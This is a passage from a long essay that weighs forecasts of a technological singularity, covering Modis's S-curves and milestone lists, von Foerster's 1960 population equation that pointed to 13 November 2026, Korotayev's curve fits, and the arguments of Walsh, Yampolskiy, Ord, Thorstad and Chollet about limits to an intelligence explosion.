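Modis had already addressed successive curves in his chapter, arguing that together they form a larger S-curve that also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves and Italy built its railways in three, and both processes came to an end. Scott Alexander gives another example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. Jets replaced propellers, and each new generation of engines raised the airspeed record until it reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour. It stayed there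 because no country had enough reason to pay for the next step.

A chain of technologies can certainly run out. But while the curve of their combined growth still looks exponential, its ceiling is as hard to find as that of any single technology.

Modis proposed a way to estimate how much of a technology's growth has been used up. The small curves that make up the big one are longest and largest around its middle, and become shorter and smaller towards its end. A worker who loads computers onto trucks might notice that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to, and could infer that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil would interpret the same change as acceleration. To tell which is right, the worker would have to check whether each new model improves on the last by less than before.

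Modis applied the method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone the longest before being replaced. Its successor, Vista, lasted a little over half as long, and so would Windows 7 if Windows 8 arrived on time in 2012. He concluded that the technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted, with XP at the midpoint. Windows 10 later went six years without a successor, from 2015 to 2021, which was longer than XP had.

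Forecasters can sometimes predict a ceiling before growth reaches it. Using data up to 1988, Modis correctly predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths, when others feared far worse. Alexander collected predictions of leveling off that failed. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to flatten, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would stop. He ranked first among these failures the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons, because the next model released did not follow it.

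Ge and colleagues' model of separate S-curves for separate technologies was a better argument than that single curve. They estimated that basic training passed its turning point in November 2024 and that training in step-by-step reasoning would do so in June 2026. After that, they wrote, growth would level off unless somebody made another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They left open whether that would happen, and it can't be determined by fitting a curve to past results.

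Alexander suggested using Lindy's law for a trend that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a process will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dated the current era of AI from 2019, seven years before he wrote. In his version of the rule, the chance that the trend lasts at least t more years is 7/(7 + t), so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The result depends on the start date. Kurzweil's computing trend is over a century old, and the same rule would give it another century. Still, the rule is a useful check on the belief that a trend will stop just when one happens to be observing it.

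### Twenty-eight milestones

Modis's second argument draws on lists of the most important events since the Big Bang, which he had gathered for a 2002 study from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and others. He acknowledged that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent, that he had supplied the dates for one, and that another consisted of his own guesses. He also acknowledged that some were weak sources, such as an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

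He had 302 events in total. He plotted them on a logarithmic time scale, looked for clusters, and took their centres as 28 milestones. The first is the Big Bang, and the last, which he dated to 1995, combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

To turn dates into amounts of change, he defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, which gives

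change = importance / years until the next milestone

Modis dated the industrial revolution to 1777. The next milestone came 123 years later, around 1900, and was a cluster that includes modern physics, electricity and the aeroplane. The one after that, which includes nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, came 50 years later, so by this definition the 1900 cluster produced roughly two and a half times as much change as the industrial revolution. But nobody measured the change or the importance. Modis gave every milestone the same importance, so his figure for change depends only on how soon the next milestone came.

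Modis fitted both an exponential and a bell-shaped curve to these numbers. The bell-shaped curve shows a logistic process's growth rate at each stage. It fitted slightly better, largely because of the last data point, and he called this weak evidence. The two curves differ more clearly in their forecasts than in how well they fit. The table compares these forecasts with the revised one he published in 2025, with his newer numbering matched to the old.

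| Milestone | Exponential, 2012 | S-curve, 2012 | S-curve, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI, counted as having arrived) |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 | 2251–2310 |

The dates in the exponential forecast get closer together because the horizontal axis of his graph shows milestone number rather than years. Each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, and the wait for the next is 2.1 times shorter. The waits after 2009 are roughly 6.5 years, 3.1 years, 1.5 years, 8 months and 4 months. Infinitely many such waits add up to a little over twelve years, so the forecast reaches infinite change around 2022. Change that grows exponentially with milestone number therefore grows hyperbolically in calendar time, as in Yudkowsky's example of researchers who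 run on their own ever faster computers.

Change did not become infinite in 2022, which is good evidence against the hyperbola. This is weaker evidence against Kurzweil, who expected growth to be exponential over time but always finite.

### AI joins the list

Modis checked his forecasts in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022). Under the exponential forecast, five new milestones should have occurred by then, but he found none. He wrote that there had been many smaller events but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". He kept his forecast dates of 2033 and 2078 and suggested what might happen on them: first a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with people on Mars, and then teleportation or the creation of life. Boyer had been gloomier when he supplied his list, giving the next two milestones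 as humans devastating the environment and humans disappearing.

The wait soon ended when *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, a preprint by Modis, counted AI as the latest milestone. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) dated it to 2023. Modis had also rebuilt the data, and the new study has 14 milestones, starting with the control of fire, drawn from 128 events. These came from Sagan, Boyer, a list by Modis and a colleague, and 25 events that ChatGPT proposed and Modis edited. He emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and thanks two of them for one or two suggestions each. ChatGPT's list is hardly an independent source, since a language model learns from what people have already written about history.

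The S-curve predicted a wait of 38 years after 1995, until 2033, while the exponential predicted 14. If AI in 2023 counts as the milestone, the actual wait was 28 years, so the S-curve came closer. Modis had also named AI as a candidate in advance. But he had warned that the exponential's date for the singularity could easily be off by more than twenty years. If his S-curve dates are equally uncertain, any milestone between 2013 and 2053 would have counted as a success.

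The revision also moved the peak of change from the mid-1990s to a point between the internet and AI, at about 2016 by interpolation. The milestone after AI moved from 2078 to about 2051. Modis regards his old conclusion as reinforced, but he now forecasts considerably faster change than before. His later forecast also puts the turning point later, as happened in the simulated epidemic of Sandberg and colleagues.

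The dates also depend on how events are grouped into milestones. The 2023 milestone includes both social media and AI. In his 2012 chapter, Modis mentioned a woman who told him he should have counted Facebook, and he wondered whether anybody would remember it in a thousand years. His rule is to date a milestone to when society begins to feel it, and society felt social media well before 2023, perhaps not long after 2009, the first date the exponential predicted. A different grouping could therefore move Modis's latest milestone by more than a decade. That one match would still not make the exponential fit, because it predicted four more milestones by 2021.

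Modis is more cautious in his most recent paper, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), which calls the milestones a "heuristic indicator" and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. The next cluster of milestones, around 2050, would probably combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He still can't calculate how much change AI has brought, because his formula needs the date of the milestone after it. If that milestone arrived in 2030, the value for AI would be about four times the peak of his curve, which would be strong evidence against the S-curve. This would be a real test if Modis said beforehand what counts as a milestone.

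### Is the singularity always now?

When Kurzweil's book came out, the journalist Kevin Drum pointed out in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) that its version of the milestone chart stopped about thirty years before the present. Drum wrote that he already agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, but when he extended the chart's line to the previous month, he found that major inventions should by then be coming about a week apart.

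Kevin Kelly took this further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800, and that someone who draws it in a thousand years will find one then.

In Modis's list, from the first galaxies to the aeroplane, the wait for the next milestone is usually about half the earlier milestone's age. Life began four billion years ago, and the next milestone came 1.9 billion years later. Writing is about 4,900 years old, and the next milestone came after some 2,500 years. If the wait is always half the age, it shrinks to zero as the age does, and the age is zero on the day someone draws the chart. Kelly was therefore right that the date of this singularity comes from the person drawing the chart, though he was wrong that any exponential would do this, because a plain exponential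 bends on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

Kurzweil largely conceded the point. He told Drum, and later Kelly, that nobody can validly extend a line when the time axis is logarithmic, and that the chart shows only that change has sped up in the past. He also told Kelly that by "singularity" he had always meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinity, and he agreed that the growth leading up to it is smooth. His position is consistent with the rest of his work, but it means the milestones cannot support 2045 or any other date for the singularity.

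Even on an ordinary time axis, which Kurzweil prefers, the milestones arrive more slowly than his estimate implies. He estimates that the rate of innovation doubles every ten years. If milestones followed that rate and one took the 45 years from 1950 to 1995, the next would have come by about 2005 and there would have been seven by 2025, but Modis counts one.

### What people remember

Modis himself suggested at the end of his 2012 chapter that the milestones might never have sped up. People know more about recent events than distant ones, and the further back they look, the fewer events stand out. He wrote that this "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He later said he got the passage published despite an editor's vehement objections.

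The pattern on Kurzweil's chart can arise without any acceleration. If important events happen at a steady rate, but historians are half as likely to list an event that is twice as old, the listed events thin out with age. The typical gap between them is then a fixed fraction of how long ago they happened, as it is on the chart.

Modis's way of grouping events has the same effect, because equal intervals on a logarithmic scale cover more years the further back they lie. He groups the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles into a single milestone, although well over a hundred million years separate the earliest from the latest. He assigns the transistor and the internet to separate milestones, although they are only 45 years apart.

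In 2025, Modis answered his own doubt by arguing that people are likely to remember a handful of supremely important events, however long ago they happened. His forecasts also depend mainly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and he argued that this period is too short for people to have forgotten anything so important. He thought it unlikely that a recent milestone had gone unrecognised, since people saw the importance of the internet and AI at once.

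That is a fair reply to the worry about forgetting, but it does not address the opposite error of counting recent events as milestones too readily. Instant recognition does not prevent that error, which would matter most among the latest milestones because they determine where the curve bends. Most of the lists in the original study did not extend into the twentieth century.

Old timelines could help distinguish real acceleration from the tendency to remember recent events better. A list compiled in 1900 might have events that crowd towards 1900. If later historians have dropped most of the recent ones, the crowding comes largely from the compiler's point of view, but if they have kept them, the acceleration is more likely to be real.

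## The growth equation that predicted 13 November 2026

World population is a firmer test of runaway growth than Modis's milestones, because measuring it doesn't require judging which events are important. For nearly two thousand years, it roughly followed a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, calculated that date as Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put world population at about 8.3 billion.

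### A population that speeds up as it grows

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows population growth because more animals compete for the same food. This gives an S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed the opposite for people, who can communicate and so form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is playing a single game against nature. They reasoned that a larger coalition plays better, so each person's contribution to growth should rise with the population.

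If N is the population and a is its growth rate per head, then

dN/dt = a · N, where a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

They left the constants a₀ and k for the data to settle, and collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit had k = 0.99, which makes yearly growth almost proportional to the square of the population. Twice as many people add about four times as many new people a year. The solution is

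N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This equation is almost the simple hyperbola C/(T − t), and it matches Sandberg's growth equation with φ at about 2. Its typical error on the historical estimates was 7%.

Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) explains the mechanism through invention. Each person has some chance of making a discovery, discoveries raise the food supply, and more food supports more people. The original paper was vaguer. It relied on cooperation and observed that people had always developed enough technology to feed themselves.

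The exact day was a joke. The calculation gave 2026.87, with a margin of five and a half years either way. That figure falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the population biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

It is less clear how much of the rest was a joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, noted that von Foerster seriously defended the paper against his critics, and once wrote a withering reply to a letter before learning that the letter was a joke. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalled in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster wanted to show that projecting a fixed model forward is hopeless, and to persuade people to act on population growth. The subtitle of von Foerster's paper supports Rocha's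 account, because it makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. So does a passage that extends the formula backwards to a solitary "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### How the forecast did

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Time to the next doubling, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
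| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 34 years |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 26 years |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 19 years |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 14 years |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3½ years |

For about thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a comment he published in *Science* in 1987, when this was still true, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula then overtook the actual population because its growth kept accelerating while real growth did not. It predicted today's 8.3 billion people for 2004, and its figure for 2020 was more than three times too high. Even if the date is moved to mid-2032, the latest its margin of error allows, the formula predicts 33 billion people in November 2026.

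Commentators disagree about when the formula failed. MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to falter around 1993. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, dated the departure to the early 1970s in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). Alexander put it at 1961. The dates differ mainly because the total population and its growth rate fell below the formula's predictions at different times. Population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, when the formula required only about 1.6%. Growth fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s, but by then the population was so far above the curve that it stayed above it for almost another twenty years. Alexander's date is too early for a departure from the formula, though it is close to when growth stopped speeding up.

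### Why more income stopped producing more people

The loop requires that more people produce more resources and that more resources produce more people. The first link held up well, because food production largely kept pace with population, as von Foerster expected.

The second link, from higher production to a larger population, broke. For most of history, when a society learned to produce more, more of its children survived, and the larger population consumed the gain, so income per head hardly rose. Alexander dated England's escape from this pattern to about 1650, when population and income per head began to rise together. He cited a suggestion by Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who argued with Felten about hyperbolic growth, that production had begun to grow faster than the population could. The link failed more completely in the twentieth century, as people who could afford larger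 families chose to have fewer children.

Fernández-Villaverde's *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026) attributes the fall in births to modern life, which makes it easy to have no children and more expensive to have a third. He and his colleague Patrick Norrick estimated that women now have an average of about 2.2 children each, or fewer. According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a Chinese news report on their study, they expect the world population to peak at 9 billion in 2056. The United Nations had forecast a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

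Cohen criticised von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave out that choice, but the criticism is unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to just over two children. The average has since fallen to about that level, mostly without the taxes and laws proposed in 1960, although China did impose a one-child policy.

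The hyperbola would have failed even if everybody had wanted as many children as possible, because pregnancy and childhood take too long for a population to keep up with it. Kenya's population grew by nearly 4% a year around 1980, which is among the fastest rates any country has sustained through births. To follow the formula, the whole world's population would have had to grow that fast by about 2002, and by about 14% a year by 2020. Growth actually fell behind the formula a few decades before biology would have forced it to, because people had smaller families.

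### Was a singularity cancelled in 1960?

Alexander argued that the population loop had also been driving the economy. For thousands of years the world economy doubled faster and faster, on a trend that would have reached infinite output in the early twenty-first century. Korotayev cites two calculations that put the date at about 2005, the first by Rein Taagepera in 1976. But around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking. Alexander concluded that the singularity had been "cancelled", because growth in technology depended on growth in the number of people who could invent things.

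Machines made up for part of the shortage. A tractor does the work of many farmhands, and factories can build tractors much faster than families can raise children. But a tractor can't invent a better tractor. More money used to mean more food, more people and eventually more inventors. In the industrial economy, it still bought more machines and sent more people to college, but it no longer increased the population.

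Alexander thought AI could repair the loop. If a computer program can do research about as well as a person, people can add researchers by buying more computers, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. The programs' discoveries make the economy grow, which pays for still more computers. The programs need not be much cleverer than people for this to work. He expected some other bottleneck to stop the process eventually, but only after things had become "very strange".

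He called all of this very speculative, and the explanation based on the number of inventors is weaker than the rest. The number of researchers kept rising after 1960 because a growing share of the population went into research. If growth depended only on the number of inventors, it should have kept accelerating for a while. It didn't, probably because the easy discoveries are made first, as Alexander mentioned. That would fit the long fall in research productivity that Clark described to the IMF. AI therefore has to turn money into researchers faster than discoveries get harder to make. The narrower loop, in which AI improves AI, faces the same difficulty.

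Still, the argument answers a common objection from sceptics, who point out that economic growth has been fairly steady for sixty years and ask why it should ever speed up. On Alexander's account, we should expect steady growth while one link in the loop is missing, so those sixty years are poor evidence about an economy in which machines can do the inventing. They do show that the old trend is no reason to expect a singularity. If AI closes the loop again, growth will follow a new curve, and the old predictions of 2005 and 2026 will have no bearing on where it leads.

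### The same curve in the milestones

Korotayev found von Foerster's hyperbola in Modis's list of milestones, the one Kurzweil had used in his 2005 book. He left out the Big Bang, as Kurzweil had, and took the remaining 27 milestones. For each one he divided one year by the wait until the next, which gives a rate in milestones per year. Then he looked for the hyperbola that came closest to those rates. The result was

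y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

According to this formula, the world was passing one milestone a century around 1829 and one every thousand years around the year 29. The curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.999).

He then did the same with a list of 20 turning points by Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist. Panov had compiled it in Moscow without knowing of Modis's work, from entirely different sources, most of them Russian. Only one turning point, the origin of life, has much the same name and date in both lists. Yet the best-fitting curve was almost identical, with an R² of 0.999 again and a singularity in 2027.

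Korotayev started with "lots of complaints" about how both men had chosen, described and dated their events. But the two lists agreed with each other and with von Foerster's equation, which persuaded him that a simple law has governed evolution on Earth for four billion years. He attributed the dates' closeness to 2026 largely to coincidence, though.

### How much a close fit proves

The R² of 0.999 describes a fit on a logarithmic scale, across rates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred million, so it can be this high even when the formula makes large errors. For example, Modis's list has 1.6 million years between the first stone tools and the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, while the formula gives 1.1 million. Between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, the list has 71 million years and the formula gives 102 million.

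The date is even less certain than the waits. Refitting the curve to the same milestones with the singularity in 2010 or 2060 still gives an R² of 0.999, and putting it in 2100 gives 0.998. Only the last few milestones affect the date, because moving it by decades makes no visible difference to a wait as long as the one between the dinosaurs and the apes. The final wait in Panov's list, the 41 years from 1950 to the collapse of communism in 1991, is enough by itself to put the singularity in the mid-2020s. Panov used a different method on the same list and got 2004.

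The shape of the curve is also partly built in. The waits in Modis's list are usually about half the milestone's age, so the rate is about 2 divided by the age. This is Korotayev's equation, except that Korotayev measures age back from 2029.

Fading memory can produce the same pattern, as Modis suspected. If events happened at a steady rate but people listed half as many at twice the age, 27 listed events drawn at random over the same span of time would typically give an R² of about 0.97. Reaching 0.999 takes unusually regular spacing, which Modis's logarithmic grouping tends to produce. Many of Panov's turning points are the boundaries of geological eras and archaeological periods, which earlier scholars had drawn more finely for recent times.

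The second list shows that the pattern wasn't a quirk of Modis's taste, but it could still come from a bias that both men shared, such as knowing more about recent events.

New milestones test the formula better than another fit to old ones. Korotayev's formula puts the next four milestones after the internet (1995) in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis has counted one, AI in 2023. Either the acceleration has stopped or the events never accelerated, and we can't determine which from the list.

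### A turning point, or only a deadline

Korotayev interpreted 2029 as a turning point after which change slows down, not as a singularity, and he thought the slowdown had already begun. His main reason was the population curve, which followed the same equation with almost the same date but bent into an S-curve several decades before that date. He argued that von Foerster had in a sense discovered a real singularity, the period in which thousands of years of acceleration gave way to deceleration.

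He was right that the hyperbola had to end. Neither a population nor the number of inventions in a year can become infinite, so either must leave such a curve before the date it points to. But quantities can leave the same kind of curve in different ways. Population growth slowed after the 1960s and may turn into decline within a few decades, while the world economy, which had been on a similar curve, settled into fairly steady growth. We therefore can't use the equation to predict what a third quantity will do when it leaves the curve, and Korotayev's forecast of a slowdown needs its own evidence.

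Von Foerster's fit is better evidence of a past feedback than the milestones are, because it compares a proposed mechanism with estimates of a real quantity. But the fit doesn't show that his mechanism was the right one. The estimates for the early centuries are also partly guesswork, and a good fit to them could not show how long people would keep having larger families as output rose. Total population was a poor guide to this even while the change was happening. In 1975 the world still had 13% more people than the formula predicted, although the number of children per woman had been falling for about ten years.

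## The argument that intelligence itself has limits

Population could never have followed von Foerster's curve to the end, partly because children take years to raise. Engineers can copy a computer program in seconds, so if machine intelligence doesn't grow explosively, something else must limit it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, looked for that limit in intelligence itself. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years, but gave six reasons why their intelligence might not then grow exponentially. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had made most of the same points in 2015, but in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) he reexamined them and found them weaker than they had looked.

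### Speed and intelligence

Computers keep getting faster, but Walsh argued that speed alone does not make anything more intelligent. Adapting a remark of Vinge's, he wrote that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might play quite well. He added that the Intel 286, a 1980s processor, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster. That is true because somebody has already written a speech recognition program that needs only more time. Walsh's argument is stronger because nobody has written the dog's chess program.

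Hutter distinguished a speed explosion, in which computing power rises rapidly, from an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If engineers speed up the whole simulation, an hour-long conversation still takes an hour by the inhabitants' clocks, so they notice no change within it. If the inhabitants can see the physical world, people there appear to slow down, but not to become less intelligent. Outside observers see the activity speed up until they can no longer follow it, and eventually it may look like random noise, as thoroughly compressed data does. So neither group would necessarily observe an intelligence explosion, even if one occurred.

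The result is different if only the minds speed up. They can think for longer about each thing they observe and should make better decisions, until they run short of new information. AIs doing research in a data centre would be in roughly this position, because they would still have to wait for chips and laboratory experiments. But a program no cleverer than a good scientist that ran a thousand times faster would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. That could easily be a singularity in Clark's sense of drastically faster science, though it would not be an intelligence explosion.

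### Can a clever machine improve how it learns?

Walsh also asked why the explosion should start at human level. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they thought, and it isn't clear whether a machine would have to beat the average person or the smartest one who ever lived. Yampolskiy answered with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything that any computer can. But a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could do the same, and laptops have not set off an intelligence explosion. A better answer is that people currently design AI, so a machine that matches them at that job can begin to replace them. Even matching them may not be enough, because people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence, as Yampolskiy had pointed out in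 2015.

Walsh also objected that being good at a task is different from being able to improve the way one learns, and both men thought highly of this objection. By 2016 deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had transformed speech recognition. But this had done nothing to improve deep learning itself, and researchers had to work out each improvement themselves. People, too, can learn a new skill much more easily than they can learn to learn, and average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over a century. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research too. That is true, but it doesn't explain how anyone gets from today's machines to a superintelligence.

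The evidence since 2016 is a better reply. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists several cases in which AI has helped to improve AI, including systems that found better ways to train neural networks, designed a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, and ran experiments to improve other systems. Anthropic describes how its staff went from copying snippets of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. AI that can program helps people build better AI, which speech recognition did not. How much it helps depends on the returns to AI research, which economists have tried to measure.

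### Improvements that shrink

Good's loop fizzles out if the improvements shrink quickly enough. Walsh gave the example of a system whose every improvement is half the size of the last:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

It never gets beyond doubling its original intelligence. Yampolskiy answered with another series whose terms shrink towards zero:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞

This sum has no limit. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, and the next eight, so going far enough always adds another half.

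| Terms added | Each term half the last | Terms 1, 1/2, 1/3, … |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 2.000 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.000 | 14.39 |

Yampolskiy is right that shrinking gains don't necessarily imply a ceiling. But his series grows far too slowly to be an explosion. It needs 12,367 terms to pass ten times the starting level, which would take more than a thousand years if each new generation of AI took a month.

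Neither series includes the time between improvements, which Ord calls the generation time. He proved that a process of this kind reaches infinity by a finite date only if the gains add up without limit while the generation times add up to a finite total. With Yampolskiy's shrinking gains, intelligence grows ever more slowly if every generation takes equally long. If the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, intelligence grows at a constant rate, because the gains and the times shrink in proportion. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on their own computers, intelligence passes every finite level by a fixed date.

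Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades to develop, and a better method of training a large model takes months. An AI can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. With any minimum generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a finite date. If a measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next, many people would mistake the curve for a hyperbola. But continuing that pattern gives roughly e^(0.05t²) after t months, which is finite at every date.

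Ord finds it quite plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the research, settle into a new, much faster exponential, and then level off. If that level is high enough, this would still be Good's intelligence explosion.

### Thorstad's case

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks believers in the singularity have not adequately supported their conclusion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) granted that AI might approach human intelligence but doubted that it would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in under 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argued that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, not that such growth is physically impossible.

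He gave several reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies put more people and money into the work. A single bottleneck can also slow a whole process. If engineers can speed up only the parts of a program that take nine-tenths of its running time, the program can never run more than ten times faster.

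These arguments make a slow or interrupted rise more likely, but they don't rule out a fast one. In response to the suggestion that AI researchers might escape diminishing returns, Thorstad said that the difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them. That seems right, but as Alexander argued, AI could also supply more researchers, perhaps faster than the problems get harder.

Thorstad's last reason was that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponentially more computing led to roughly linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anybody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

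But the chess result depends on the scale. Ord explains that Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players, are logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither Elo nor the odds is obviously the right measure of intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it supports his demand that people who predict a thousandfold increase in intelligence explain what they are measuring.

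Thorstad was most convincing when he answered the philosophers who had defended the singularity. Chalmers had claimed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, the fourth step of Good's argument holds. Chalmers's evidence was that the small difference between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This is very weak evidence for a claim about every later generation of machines. Thorstad objected that it is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

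Bostrom's argument uses a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. An intelligence explosion needs high optimisation power and low recalcitrance for a long time. Bostrom suggested that quick improvements might follow once somebody had copied a human brain into a computer. Thorstad agreed that the first ones could come quickly, but saw no reason to think they would continue for long enough, and noted that Bostrom also expected diminishing returns.

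In reply, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety, and they also defend the strong version with data on machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another philosophical reply, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but defends the possibility of rapid changes that matter for safety. Retreating to a weaker claim does not answer Thorstad's objection to the strong one, but it allows someone to accept most of his paper and still expect AI to improve alarmingly fast.

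One disagreement about the reply was over whether copies of an AI would add as much as new researchers. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assumed that doubling the number of AI researchers roughly doubles the research effort. A reader objected that identical copies don't bring their own ideas and training, as newly hired researchers do. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. The reader accepted that a few copies of a talented engineer would help roughly in proportion to their number, but thought that a large company staffed only by her copies would be "a literal groupthink factory", since they would all share her blind spots. This is a good reason to expect that, once there are many copies, doubling their number would less than double the output, but not to expect the extra copies to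 add nothing.

### One intelligence or many skills

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that there is no general intelligence that could explode, because intelligence is specialized, as a human's is for being human. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary, in which the brain is one piece of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and the environment is currently the bottleneck. If so, improving the brain alone would achieve little. Kevin Kelly argued in the same year that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale along which machines could advance.

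Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied, in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including the vast majority in which the past doesn't help predict the future. In a world with patterns, he argued, some methods are plainly more general than others.

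Yudkowsky's example was a coin that may be biased. Somebody who always gives heads a 73% chance does well with one particular coin. A rule that goes back to the eighteenth century does well with a coin of any bias. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads next at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of about 67% that the next flip will be heads. But if a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, a person would notice the pattern and the rule would never detect it. People are more general than the rule, and in the same sense more general than an octopus. As Yudkowsky pointed out, people have walked on the Moon, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for it.

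Mind Matters (2018) quotes another of Chollet's arguments, that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than its own. The same reasoning would have ruled out the aeroplane in 1900. What one brain can do alone also matters little, because a company can run many copies of an AI that share what they learn. Chollet himself attributes most human achievements to that kind of cooperation.

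Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence is more useful. He compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *francois chollet on the end of scaling*. He designed the ARC puzzles to test whether a system can handle problems it has not practised. People consistently score above 95% on the original set, but OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model, reached only about 10%.

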